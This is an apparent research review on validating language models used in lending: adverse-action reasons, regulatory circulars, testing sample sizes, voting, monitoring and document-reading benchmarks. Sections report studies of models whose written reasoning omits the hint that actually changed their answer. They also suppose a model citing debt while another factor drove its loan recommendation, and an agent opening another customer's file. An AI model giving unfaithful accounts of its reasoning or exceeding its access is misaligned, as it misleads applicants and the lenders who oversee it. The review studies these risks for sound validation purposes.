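The debt ratio is the applicant's only problem when the comparison is with people who only just passed, but late payments are the biggest problem when it is with all applicants. Both answers are acceptable, so even a simple scorecard has no single true reason for a refusal. But anyone with the weights and the averages can repeat the calculation and show that the reasons came from the factors the scorecard used.

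Explaining more complicated statistical models requires more elaborate methods. A common one, Shapley values, estimates each input's contribution by averaging how much the output changes when that input is added to different combinations of the others. This method still requires a fixed list of inputs, which a language model doesn't have.

### Why a language model's stated reason may be wrong

A lender can ask a language model to recommend a decision and explain it. The model might answer that the applicant's debts are too high for their income. This explanation is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it matches what drove the recommendation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does match.

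*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

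The equivalent of the hint in a loan file could be an applicant's surname or a broker's remark that the applicant "seems a bit shaky". A model could be influenced by either and then write a plausible explanation that cites the applicant's debt instead.

A language model can wrongly explain how it did even simple arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one.

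Unfaithful explanations are rarer in some tests. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model that answers yes to both and argues well for each must have given at least one bad explanation. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The test only catches explanations that lead to a contradiction, which may be why the same Claude model did so much better than with the hints.

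These studies show that a lender can't rely on a language model's explanation alone to meet a legal duty to describe the factors actually considered. They don't show how often a model would give a false reason for denying a loan, because none of them tested loan decisions and lenders now have newer models to choose from.

A lender can test the stated reason by changing the facts. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 19 of 20 runs and gives the applicant's monthly debt payments of $2,500 as the reason. The lender changes the payments to $2,000, which lowers the debt-to-income ratio from 44.8% to 35.9%, and runs the file 20 more times. If the model still recommends refusal in 18 of them, debt wasn't the principal reason. The test is easy to run, but it only checks reasons that someone thought to check, so it would not reveal that the broker's remark had affected the recommendation.

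Human underwriters can also give reasons that aren't their real ones, and the law has always accepted that risk. Regulation B classifies any credit evaluation system that isn't a statistically sound scoring system as judgmental. When a lender uses a judgmental system, the reasons for a denial must relate to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". A language model that recommends decisions would probably count as judgmental, although it isn't a person. If an underwriter reads the file and decides independently, the notice can give the underwriter's reasons. If the underwriter accepts the recommendation after a glance, nobody has reviewed the factors the notice is supposed to describe. A lender can avoid this problem by letting a scorecard or a fixed rule make the decision and taking the reasons from that.

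### Do the CFPB's circulars on algorithms still stand?

The CFPB addressed complex algorithms in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer law. In Circular 2022-03 it concluded that lenders can't use a model's complexity to excuse not giving specific reasons for a denial. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders can't pick the closest item on the CFPB's sample form if it isn't the actual reason. If a lender's algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, for example, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably not be enough.

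In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents and described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* does not list the 2023 circular, so that circular still stands. The formal status of the 2022 circular matters less, because the 2023 one repeats its main conclusion.

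The circulars were never binding. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from ECOA, Regulation B and the official comments, all of which still apply. Applicants can also sue under ECOA, so enforcement doesn't depend on the CFPB alone.

### Does a document reader avoid the problem?

A lender can address the problem of unfaithful explanations by using its language model only to read documents and having a fixed rule or a scorecard make the decision. If the lender refuses every application with a debt-to-income ratio above 43%, it knows exactly which factor it used.

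But the factor's value can be wrong, as it was for the mortgage applicant whose lender treated a month as four weeks. The notice citing that applicant's debts arguably complies with Regulation B, because it accurately describes the factor the lender considered and the rule does not require the lender's figure to be correct.

The CFPB said in 2023 that notices should help people "rectify mistakes made by creditors". This one probably wouldn't, because the applicant knows that the right monthly income is $5,575 but the lender doesn't have to disclose in the notice that it used $5,175. Mortgage applicants have a right to a copy of the lender's appraisal of the home, and anyone refused because of a credit report can get the report and dispute it. Regulation B gives applicants no similar right to see the lender's income calculation.

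Other reading errors could break the rules outright. For example, the language model might overlook a pay stub that the applicant has already sent, and the lender might then refuse the application as incomplete. That reason is not acceptable because the application was complete.

The reply is weakest when the model reading the documents also makes judgements. An applicant might have base pay of $5,200 a month, monthly debt payments of $2,380, and overtime that fell from $6,000 to $3,000 a year. If the model uses the two-year average of $375 a month for overtime, the debt-to-income ratio is 42.7% and the application passes. If it uses the current $250, the ratio is 43.7% and the application fails. The principal reason for the refusal is arguably the fall in overtime, but the notice will cite the debt ratio. If the model used the lower figure because of the applicant's occupation, the case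 would closely resemble the CFPB's example of a refusal based on someone's profession. The lender would then need to know why the model used that figure, which raises the problem of faithfulness again.

Reading errors can also affect one group more than another. Suppose 1,000 qualified people from each group apply, 10% of group A and 30% of group B earn overtime pay, and the model misreads one overtime record in ten. If every misreading led to a denial, the lender would wrongly deny 10 people from group A and 30 from group B. The approval rates would be 99% and 97%, a ratio of 98%, so a lender that only looked for ratios below 80% would not flag the difference.

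The lender can make these errors easier to catch by putting the income figure in the notice. If the notice says "Debts too high for income, based on monthly income of $5,175," an applicant who earns $5,575 a month can see the mistake and call the lender. "Debts too high for income" alone gives the applicant nothing to check. Regulation B neither requires nor forbids including the figure.

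## Applying validation, documentation and challenge to a language model

Regulators and loan buyers tell lenders to control their AI but don't explain how to check whether a model reads income figures correctly. Some practitioners have tried to work that out by adapting the 2011 guidance. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) goes through validation part by part and lists the extra tests that generative models need. All seven authors work at Wells Fargo, though the views are their own. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026), by practitioners at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, proposes running the same task many times and studying the whole range of answers.

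These methods work much better for some tasks than for others. An underwriter can check a calculated income against the documents within days, but a default takes years to show up, and there is no single right way to write a credit memo.

### Conceptual soundness

A validator can judge the toy scorecard's design by examining its inputs, its data and its response to small changes. With a rented language model, the validator can test only the response to small changes. The developer doesn't normally share the training data, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of so much data anyway.

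Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore turn to the bank's own choices. A validator asks why the bank picked this model, what weaknesses researchers have reported in it, why the prompt is worded as it is, and whether the model can take in the whole of a long tax return. The validator also compares the model with a simpler method. If an ordinary form reader finds the overtime box as reliably, the bank has little reason to accept the extra risk. Tavasoli, Sharbaf and Madani (2025), in *Responsible Innovation*, begin with the same question and suggest using fixed rules for decisions that compliance depends on and the language model only for language tasks.

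A bank can also leave the arithmetic to ordinary code. *VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) describes a system in which the language model only picks a formula from a library and fills in its inputs. The code then checks the inputs and calculates the result. For overtime, the formula would add two yearly amounts and divide by 24, and the code would stop if one year were missing. A validator could inspect that formula as easily as a scorecard's.

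Ko and colleagues tested VerifiQuant on questions that don't support a valid number, for example because an input is missing. It still gave a number 10.4% of the time, compared with 27.5% for a program that received the same checks as text in its prompt. But VerifiQuant answered only 84% of the questions that did have a valid answer. These were finance problems with a known formula, which are much tidier than loan files. VerifiQuant also can't detect a plausible misreading. If the model reads $4,500 as $5,400, the code will divide the wrong total by 24 without raising an error, so the validator still has to test how accurately the model reads its inputs.

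### Outcomes analysis: what counts as an error

Outcomes analysis of a scorecard is slow because the lender has to wait to see whether its predictions were right. When a language model reads income from documents, the lender can compare the model's figures with documents it already has, so it can test the model on old applications before using it on new ones.

The lender has to define an error before it looks at any results. In the overtime example, it could count the reader's qualifying monthly income as an error if it differs by more than $10 from the figure two underwriters reach separately, using the same documents and the lender's written overtime rule.

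A $10 difference moves the first applicant's debt-to-income ratio by less than 0.1 points, so anything smaller is practically rounding. The lender compares the final income figure because the reader might find both overtime amounts and the averaging code might then wrongly divide by 12. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues at the Italian firm Prometeia recommend testing the whole system for this reason, as many failures arise between its parts.

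The written rule has to settle the judgement calls. If overtime is falling, for instance, the reader's answer can't be judged right or wrong until the lender's rule specifies either the two-year average or the current amount.

The lender should also count the files that the reader sends to a person without giving a figure. These aren't errors, but if the lender didn't count them, a reader that sent every file to a person would get a perfect score.

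### How many files the test needs

Suppose the lender wants to show that the reader gets fewer than 1% of files wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen files would be 0.99 to the power of n. The lender wants this chance to be at most 5%, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

which rounds up to 299 files. If the reader gets all of them right, the lender can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. At 15 minutes a file, each of the two underwriters needs about 75 hours to work out the correct answers.

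Even a good reader will often fail this test, because one with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of reading 299 files without a mistake. The lender could allow one error, but it would then need 473 files and would have to choose that design before testing starts.

A pass is also weak evidence about small groups of applicants. If 8% of applicants have overtime, about 24 of the 299 files will include it. Getting all 24 right is consistent with an error rate on overtime files as high as 11.7%. To show that the rate is below 1% for overtime, the lender needs 299 files with overtime, and another 299 for each other document type or group of applicants it wants to test separately. Testing four document types for each of two groups of applicants takes eight sets of 299, or 2,392 files.

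Few lenders will test every combination, so most have to choose which ones to test. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest sorting the test cases into clusters of similar text and looking for clusters where the model does badly. They also suggest altering the input in ways that shouldn't change the answer, such as adding misspellings. For a pay stub, a lender might tilt the photograph or swap the order of the two yearly columns.

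The lender can use the same files to test each new version of the model. But if staff keep rewording the prompt until the model passes on those files, passing becomes weak evidence of how it will handle others. The lender should keep some test files that the people who write the prompt never see.

### Running one file many times

A scorecard gives the same answer every time, so a validator only needs to run each case once. Garcia-Lorite and Merino tested a language model by describing a borrower with €60,000 in annual income, €24,000 in annual debt payments and no missed payments. The prompt included the rules for classifying risk, which classed a debt ratio between 30% and 50% as medium risk. The borrower's ratio was 40%, so the right answer was medium.

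They asked a small Google model the question in five wordings, 100 times per wording at each of three randomness settings. The share of right answers depended strongly on the wording, and the wrong answers put the borrower in the high-risk category. Asking the model to review the ratio didn't reliably help, and such changes sometimes made the results worse.

With one wording of the prompt, some answers opened with "High risk" and then corrected themselves a few lines later. A validator who reads the whole answer would count every response to that prompt as correct. But if a lender's software copies only the first line into the loan file, it wrongly records those borrowers as high risk. The validator therefore has to define an error according to how the lender uses the output.

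The same method can measure whether a control works. If a reader gets an applicant's income wrong in 8 of 100 runs, and in 2 of 100 after the lender adds an instruction, the instruction removed 75% of the errors on that file. The result holds only for the conditions tested. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked for music recommendations, the answers varied less if they supplied all the information in a single prompt or an uploaded file than if they split it across two prompts. A lender whose production system uploads scanned forms should test with scanned forms.

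A lender needs a large sample of files even if it runs the model several times on each one. Ten runs on each of 30 files show how much the answers vary on those files, but they don't test the model on form layouts from employers outside the sample.

### Majority voting

Since answers vary, a lender might run each file three times and use the figure that appears at least twice. Suppose each run is wrong 2% of the time and the errors are independent. The chance that at least two of the three runs are wrong is

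3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.0012

or about 0.12%. In 10,000 loans, voting would cut the number of errors from 200 to 12.

The errors often aren't independent. An average error rate of 2% could mean that the reader has a 2% chance of misreading any file on each run, in which case voting works well. It could also mean that the reader gets the same 2% of files wrong every time, perhaps because a few employers print overtime in an unusual place. Then all three runs give the same wrong figure, and voting doesn't correct it. The second pattern is plausible because every run uses the same weights, prompt and page.

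Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied this pattern by asking models general knowledge and science questions and sampling 15 more answers to each question they got wrong. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from run to run, but about as many that appeared every time. A method that looks for disagreement between runs did no better than chance at spotting the repeated errors. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model that planned workflows. On 24 of the 25 tasks where the vote had picked a wrong plan, a new vote picked the same wrong plan.

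This is a problem for one of the tests that Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend, which regenerates an answer several times and treats inconsistency as a sign that the model made something up. The test misses wrong answers that the model gives consistently, though Bhattacharyya and colleagues also say that a bank should always have people check a sample.

Anchan and Sen (2026) show mathematically in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that extra votes can't reduce the error rate below a floor set by shared failures. In their simplest case, the floor is the correlation between runs times the error rate of a single run. The table applies this formula to 10,000 loans and a 2% error rate.

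| Correlation between runs | Errors left with three votes | Errors left with any number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 68 | 60 |
| 0.56 | 117 | 112 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 |

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that varying the prompt from run to run didn't solve the problem in competition mathematics.

The evidence on mixing models from different companies is less clear. Tan and colleagues found that a second model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that the first consistently got wrong. But they tested older models, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two responses. Each was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation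 of 0.56, the figure in the table's third row. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

Two models that are both wrong are more likely to agree in that test than on a loan file. If a question has only two options, they must give the same wrong answer, whereas an income figure can be wrong in many ways. Two companies' models that misread the same form might well return different numbers. A lender could therefore check one model against another and send every disagreement to an underwriter, without treating agreement as proof that the figure is correct.

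A check that doesn't use a language model is better still. One line of code can compare the reader's figure with the applicant's gross pay, which would expose the overtime error. The code won't misread the form for the same reasons as the model, but it needs a source for the gross pay figure.

### What a human reviewer leaves behind

Many lenders will rely on a person to catch the model's remaining errors. If the model is wrong on 2% of files and the reviewer catches 70% of those errors, 0.6% of files are still wrong, or 60 loans in 10,000. To get down to 10 loans, the reviewer would have to catch 95% of the errors.

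The 70% figure is an assumption, and a lender that relies on review should measure its own rate. It could slip 100 files with known errors into the reviewers' normal work and count how many they correct. If they correct 70, the true rate is probably between about 60% and 80%. The lender should repeat the exercise, because reviewers who rarely see an error may stop looking closely. If the rate fell to 40%, 120 wrong loans would get through.

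The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A reviewer will notice a monthly income of $55,750 more easily than one of $5,950, and the second is the kind of error in the overtime example.

### Credit memos have no answer key

Two good analysts given the same business loan would write different memos, so a validator can't score a model's memo against a single correct version. The validator can still check parts of the memo, such as whether every figure matches a source document, and a lender can require the model to give the page for each figure.

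Completeness is harder to test, but a validator could take 50 old files, each with a known problem such as the loss of a major customer, and count how many memos mention the problem. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list completeness, made-up facts and fluency as the dimensions for judging a summary.

Having people rate thousands of memos is expensive, so banks are tempted to use another language model as the judge. Payzun and colleagues list 19 pitfalls of doing this. Judges may give higher ratings to longer answers, answers from models of the same family, and answers that confidently cite invented references. Several judges may also agree because they make the same mistakes. By the formula Hossain and colleagues use, three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

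Payzun and colleagues would still use such judges, but with written scoring criteria, a fixed model version and regular comparison with expert ratings. When judges disagree strongly, the bank should have an expert review the memo rather than just average the scores.

None of this measures whether a memo emphasizes the right facts. A memo could include every fact and still lead an approver to the wrong decision by putting the lost customer on page four. The lender could give the same loan to two groups of approvers, one with the model's memo and one with an analyst's, and compare their decisions. This would show only whether the choice of memo affected decisions. Finding out which group was right would take years of repayment data.

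### Ongoing monitoring when the model changes

A scorecard stays the same until the bank changes it, so monitoring mostly checks whether the borrowers have changed. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that the traditional approach implicitly assumes a validated model produces stable outputs between reviews. But a company that hosts a language model can change it without telling the bank.

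*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes to hosted models across 29 endpoints (the addresses that software uses to reach a model) and seven providers. Two providers said they couldn't share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. The study had no way to confirm the changes, and 34 of the 37 affected models with publicly available weights, so it is weaker evidence about the closed models that many software vendors use.

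Researchers have built tools to detect such changes from outside. The method in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) regularly sends a fixed set of prompts and compares the range of answers over time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheaper method, tested on 131 endpoints, that uses inputs on which the model is almost undecided, so that even a tiny change to the model alters its answers.

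These tools show that a model has changed, but not whether its income figures have become less accurate. To find out, the lender can rerun its 299 files with known answers. If a new version gets 2% of such files wrong, the rerun has a 99.8% chance of revealing at least one error, compared with 64% for a quick check on 50 files.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a gate that blocks an update if it fails the lender's own tests. Payzun and colleagues similarly want banks to treat a new model, prompt or search tool as a controlled change, and to retest cases the system handled well, cases it got wrong before and high-risk cases. A gate works only if the lender can keep using the old version until the new one passes. If the provider has already switched versions and the new one fails, the lender can only stop using the reader until someone fixes the problem.

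Override rates are a standard measure for scorecards, but they are harder to interpret for a language model that reads income figures from documents. If underwriters corrected 3% of the figures in spring and 1% in autumn, the model may have improved or the underwriters may have stopped checking. Planting known errors and counting how many the underwriters catch would show which had happened.

### Documentation and the data behind the model

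Someone who did not build a scorecard can rebuild it from the data and good documentation, but nobody outside the developer can rebuild a language model licensed from a vendor. The bank should therefore aim to reconstruct individual answers. For each income figure, it could keep the model version, prompt, settings, documents, output and any correction by an underwriter.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues ask banks to record every setting that affects how the model picks its words, including the settings that control randomness. If the bank still can't reproduce an answer exactly, it should measure how much the answers vary. In VerifiQuant, the calculations done by code can be repeated exactly from the stored inputs, but the model may process the documents differently if it reads them again. Detailed records also create a privacy problem, because the lender ends up with more copies of people's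 pay stubs and tax forms.

The inventory needs a separate entry for each use of a language model, with its own purpose, tests and owner. If a lender uses the same product to read income, draft memos and clear conditions, a single entry for "language model" would be almost useless. Bhattacharyya and colleagues would also restrict the software so that staff can use it only for the approved task, which is more reliable than a policy document.

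Documenting the model's training data is mostly up to the companies that build it. In March 2024 the US Treasury suggested a kind of "nutrition label" for vendors' AI systems, which would state what data trained the model, where it came from and how the vendor uses data that customers submit. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry group concerned with the security of the financial system, has its own approach to describing data and its sources. Crosman (2026), in *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?*, reported in September that the council's approach was starting to catch on. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

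Such labels would help with privacy and copyright, and a lender would want to know whether a vendor trains on its applicants' pay stubs. They would help less with validation. A scorecard's data determine its weights, so a validator who learns that the data came from unusual borrowers has found a likely fault. But a validator who learns that a language model was trained on web pages, books and code still knows almost nothing about whether it will find the overtime box. The lender can measure that directly with its own test files.

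### Vendor review

When validating a vendor's scorecard, a bank can combine the vendor's evidence with its own tests. But a vendor that rents its language model from another company may know little more about the model than the bank does. The vendor's test results may come from public benchmarks or other lenders' documents. Payzun and colleagues treat benchmarks as useful for comparing models, but not as evidence that a particular bank's system works.

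Testing from the outside needs much less cooperation. The method of Garcia-Lorite and Merino uses only the model's responses, so a bank can apply it without seeing code or weights. But they note that a bank can't verify that repeated runs through a provider's service are independent. If a provider reused a stored answer, for instance, 100 identical results would represent only one run.

The bank still needs contract terms that identify the model version and require notice and testing time before the model changes, but some vendors may be unable to promise this if the model's developer doesn't promise it to them. A bank with its own test files can more easily leave such a vendor, because it can run the files through a competitor's product and compare the results.

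### Effective challenge

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes effective challenge as an adversarial process, not a document review. A validator with a statistics degree can challenge a scorecard, but knowing how to underwrite a loan is more useful for challenging the income reader. Someone has to know that two years of overtime pay should be divided by 24 to get a monthly figure, and a team that understands neural networks but not pay stubs could miss a mistake in that calculation.

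Validators also have a different kind of influence over a language model. A validator can get a bank to re-estimate its scorecard but cannot make an AI developer retrain its model. The validator can instead demand a new prompt, a fixed formula for the arithmetic, more human review or a different vendor. The bank also has to give someone the authority to switch the language model off.

Banks are starting to use AI agents for validation work. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) recommends measuring what an agent adds by comparing it with an automated process that has no language model, rather than with manual work. Otherwise the agent gets credit for improvements that came from digital records and fixed tests. In the overtime example, code that compares the calculated income with gross pay would already find the error, so an agent that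 reported it again would add nothing. If the agent ran on the same model as the income reader, it might make the same mistakes.

### Which jobs the old requirements fit

| Job | Can the lender check the result? | How well the old requirements carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting figures | Yes, within days, against the page | Well, apart from explaining the model's inner workings |
| Calculating income | Yes, within days, if the rule is clear | Well, especially if code does the arithmetic |
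| Drafting a credit memo | The facts yes, the emphasis no | Partly |
| Clearing conditions as an agent | Yes, but perhaps after the action has taken effect | Partly, with added checks on each step |
| Recommending a decision | Compliance with policy at once, default after years | Poorly |

An agent needs its own kind of test because it can reach a correct result through an improper step. For example, it might correctly record that an applicant has sent a bank statement, but open another customer's file while looking for it. Payzun and colleagues recommend inspecting the full record of what an agent did, including which tools it used, with what inputs and with whose permission.

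The old requirements work worst when a language model recommends credit decisions, even though this is the job closest to what a scorecard does. A validator can immediately check whether a recommendation follows the lender's policy, but judging whether it was a good one requires repayment data, and the model may be replaced before that data arrives. If a provider replaces its model every six months and the lender needs two years of repayment data, the lender will always be judging a model it no longer uses. Scorecards also take years to evaluate, but their weights stay fixed during that time.

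### Do the existing principles suffice?

Harker believes that examiners already have suitable tools. Garcia-Lorite and Merino give this view some support, since they hold that the principles of risk management still apply to language models, although they consider the models more complex. Others argue that the old approach no longer works because nobody can inspect the training data, providers can change models without notice, and people can use one model for almost anything.

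The training data matter least when the model reads documents and more when it recommends decisions. A lender can test document reading directly, but a model that recommends decisions may have learned patterns that no lender would choose and that checking its output against correct answers would not reveal.

Silent changes to the model are a serious practical problem, but they mainly make the annual review obsolete. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were already expected to monitor models between reviews. A lender applies the same idea more often when it reruns its test files after every update, and every week in case it missed an update.

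Open-ended use undermines the old approach most, because validation always tests whether a model works *for a stated purpose*. Garcia-Lorite and Merino consider exhaustive testing infeasible even for one task, because people can word the same request in so many ways. If a lender gives its staff a chat window and access to loan files, a validator can't define an error, let alone collect 299 examples. The old requirements can work again if the lender limits the model to a few approved jobs and tests each one, but the lender then loses some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

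The case that the principles suffice is therefore good for reading documents and calculating income, if the lender controls the prompt and can test each update, but much weaker for memos and recommendations. It also rests more on argument than on results. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report no test results, Payzun and colleagues draw on their experience without giving figures, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino tested only one invented borrower.

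## Tests of accuracy and consistency in reading documents and calculating income

The case for validating models that read income documents by testing them assumes that such models can pass. Published tests cover only parts of the task. Researchers have tested language models on bank statements, property tax certificates, scanned mortgage documents and tax returns, but in these tests they did not report how often a model calculates the correct qualifying income from a pay stub.

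### Bank statements and application data

Toles and colleagues built MortarBench from questions that users of a working mortgage chatbot had asked. They used summary statistics from 300 real bank statements to generate fictional ones, each covering 60 days and listing about 34 transactions on average. Each statement came with a data file in the standard format for US loan applications. They edited the files to produce a known answer and made four cases for each of 47 questions, or 188 in all.

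Seven models tried every case three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 77–78% of the answers exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 51%, and the weakest, Mistral Small 24B, got 32%. The leading models did well on yes-or-no questions (Gemini got 97% right) and worse when they had to pick transactions out of a statement. Gemini never left out a correct transaction, but on 37% of the transaction questions it included at least one that did not belong.

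Some of these mistakes could change a lending decision. In one case, Gemini treated a one-time housing payment as recurring because it might happen again. Counting a single $150 payment as a monthly debt would raise the second mortgage applicant's debt-to-income ratio from 41.3% to 43.9%, turning an approval into a refusal if the limit were 43%.

The scores probably understate what a lender's software can do. The prompts told the models not to write out their reasoning, and Toles and colleagues compare the set-up to pasting a loan package into a chatbot. When they asked Gemini to rate from 1 to 5 its confidence that each transaction belonged, and kept only the 5s, it got 80.5% exactly right. Letting the models search Fannie Mae's Selling Guide didn't help, probably because the guide mostly covers procedure, not questions such as whether a monthly Venmo payment to a roommate is rent. Tidalwave,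 a mortgage technology company, helped fund and write the study, and may benefit if general-purpose chatbots look inadequate.

The test was easier than real work in one respect, because the models received the statements as clean text and did not have to read blurred digits.

### Certificates and scans

Vals AI's *MortgageTax* (2026) tests models on images of 938 real property tax certificates. The models have to give the tax year, the county, the parcel number and the annual tax due. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 72.1% in September 2026, and the next 29 models scored between 67% and 71%. Vals AI stopped adding new models because it considered the results saturated.

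A plateau that far below 100% suggests that the models aren't the only limit. Some certificates may be illegible, or some expected answers debatable. In an earlier edition of the test, Vals AI attributed most reading errors to handwriting and poor scans, and found bigger differences between models on the calculation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 79.2% in that edition but 66.9% in the 2026 table, so the test or its scoring must have changed. A lender therefore can't assume 72% accuracy on its own forms.

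The calculation resembles the overtime problem, because a certificate may show only part of the year's tax. Suppose the first mortgage applicant's certificate shows one payment of $1,800, and the county collects two a year. The annual tax is $3,600, or $300 a month. A model that reports $1,800 as the annual tax understates housing costs by $150 a month, which lowers the ratio from 44.8% to 42.2% and puts the loan under a 43% limit.

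The Canadian bank BMO has run the most detailed test on mortgage scans. In *LAVA*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to apply several dozen checking rules to about 1,000 scanned documents from mortgage applications. Experts worked out the correct answers by hand. The system first converts each scan into text that preserves its tables and layout, and adds definitions of specialist terms. For arithmetic, the model writes a formula and ordinary code calculates the result. The table shows the share of answers that didn't exactly match the experts', both for the whole system and with parts of it removed.

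| Type of rule | Page images only, no extracted text | Without the separate calculator | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a piece of content | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Apply a condition | 65% | 3% | 3% |
| Reason through several steps | 67% | 29% | 28% |
| Check arithmetic | 9% | 10% | 5% |
| Check arithmetic under constraints | 66% | 56% | 7% |

Averaging overtime is probably closest to the last row, since the right calculation depends on how long the applicant has earned overtime and whether the amount is falling. The calculator cut errors in that row by seven-eighths. Rules with several steps remained a weak point even with every feature enabled.

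Unusual cases made up 10–25% of the checks. In the two hardest groups, simpler set-ups that gave the model ordinary scanned text failed on 82–92% of the unusual cases, while the whole system failed on 17% and 8%. BMO's own staff designed the system and chose the rules, and a newer model might need less help. Still, the results are a reason not to test an income reader only on ordinary pay stubs.

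### Tax returns and financial statements

Tax returns test calculation but not document reading, because the researchers supply every input. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), the company Column Tax asked models to complete 51 fairly simple US returns, and the best model completed less than a third correctly.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, repeated the exercise with current models and the 2025 tax year. Without web search, GPT-6 got 38% of the returns fully right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 40%. With web search, they got 66% and 64%. GPT-6 got 83% of the individual entries right without search, so most of its failed returns were partly correct, but one wrong entry can make every figure calculated from it wrong.

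The models did much better when they wrote software to complete the returns instead of filling them in directly. Han and colleagues had each model turn the tax forms and instructions into a program, run it on returns with known answers, and rewrite any part that gave a wrong result. They then tested the finished program on new returns. GPT-6's program got all of them right, and Claude Opus 5.5's got 85% right. A small model, Qwen 3.6 8B, never produced a program that completed a return correctly. The published percentages don't quite match whole numbers of returns out of 51 (38% would be 19 of 50, and 85% would be 34 of 40), so the comparison between the two approaches is approximate, but the difference for GPT-6 is too large for this to matter.

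A lender could have a model write the code for its overtime rule once, then test the code and freeze it, but any remaining mistake would affect every applicant with overtime income.

For lending to businesses, the evidence is mostly financial statements. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found a similar split between reading and calculating in its two AI agents, which were good at extracting relevant information from source documents but consistently failed to turn it into precise, structured work that met professional standards.

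These tests are useful for finding the steps where errors arise. A current model can usually copy one clearly printed figure, but it is much less reliable when it has to apply a rule with several steps and do the arithmetic itself. A lender can't learn its own error rate from these tests, because a real loan file is messier. It may contain a photograph of a creased pay stub, two versions of the same bank statement, and an employer whose name on the W-2 differs from the one on the deposits. Toles and colleagues also removed ambiguous and subjective questions, which is sensible in a benchmark but leaves out cases like falling overtime, where the rule itself needs interpreting. On the other hand, a lender's software can send a doubtful file to an underwriter, and most of these scores don't count that as a success.

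### Running the same file again

A model that reads documents accurately on average can still calculate two different incomes for the same applicant. In *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, Wang and Wang (2025) ran five kinds of finance and accounting task 50 times over 50 days on three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

Consistency depended on the task. Two of the models gave more than 92% of sentences the same label in all 50 runs when sorting them into forward-looking statements and others. Sorting into several categories was less consistent, and the two older or smaller models' forecasts of company earnings varied substantially. Summaries kept nearly the same meaning, but their length varied by 8–15% on average. Pooling three to five runs removed much of the variation.

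Wang and Wang also compared the models with experts who had labelled the tone of financial news. The models were more consistent than the experts in over half the cases and less consistent in under 9%. Even where the experts disagreed significantly, the models' repeated runs agreed 97–98% of the time. Such consistency is useful to a lender, but it can also hide difficult cases. If two underwriters disagree about an applicant's falling overtime, the lender learns that the file needs a judgement, which it would not learn from fifty identical answers from a model.

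Later work supports the finding for simple labels. Megahed, Chen and colleagues had 14 models classify 1,350 financial news articles five times each, and all five runs agreed on 90–98% of the articles.

Current models are less consistent on harder work. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had models analyse the same simulated data three times to decide whether stock returns were predictable. When returns were not predictable, all three runs reached the same conclusion on 80% of the datasets for Anthropic's Opus, and on 85% and 70% for OpenAI's Sol and Terra. This isn't a replication of Wang and Wang, because the task is different and gives the model many more choices. A lender should probably expect consistency close to that of the labels when a model copies a figure, and more variation when it chooses how to treat unusual income.

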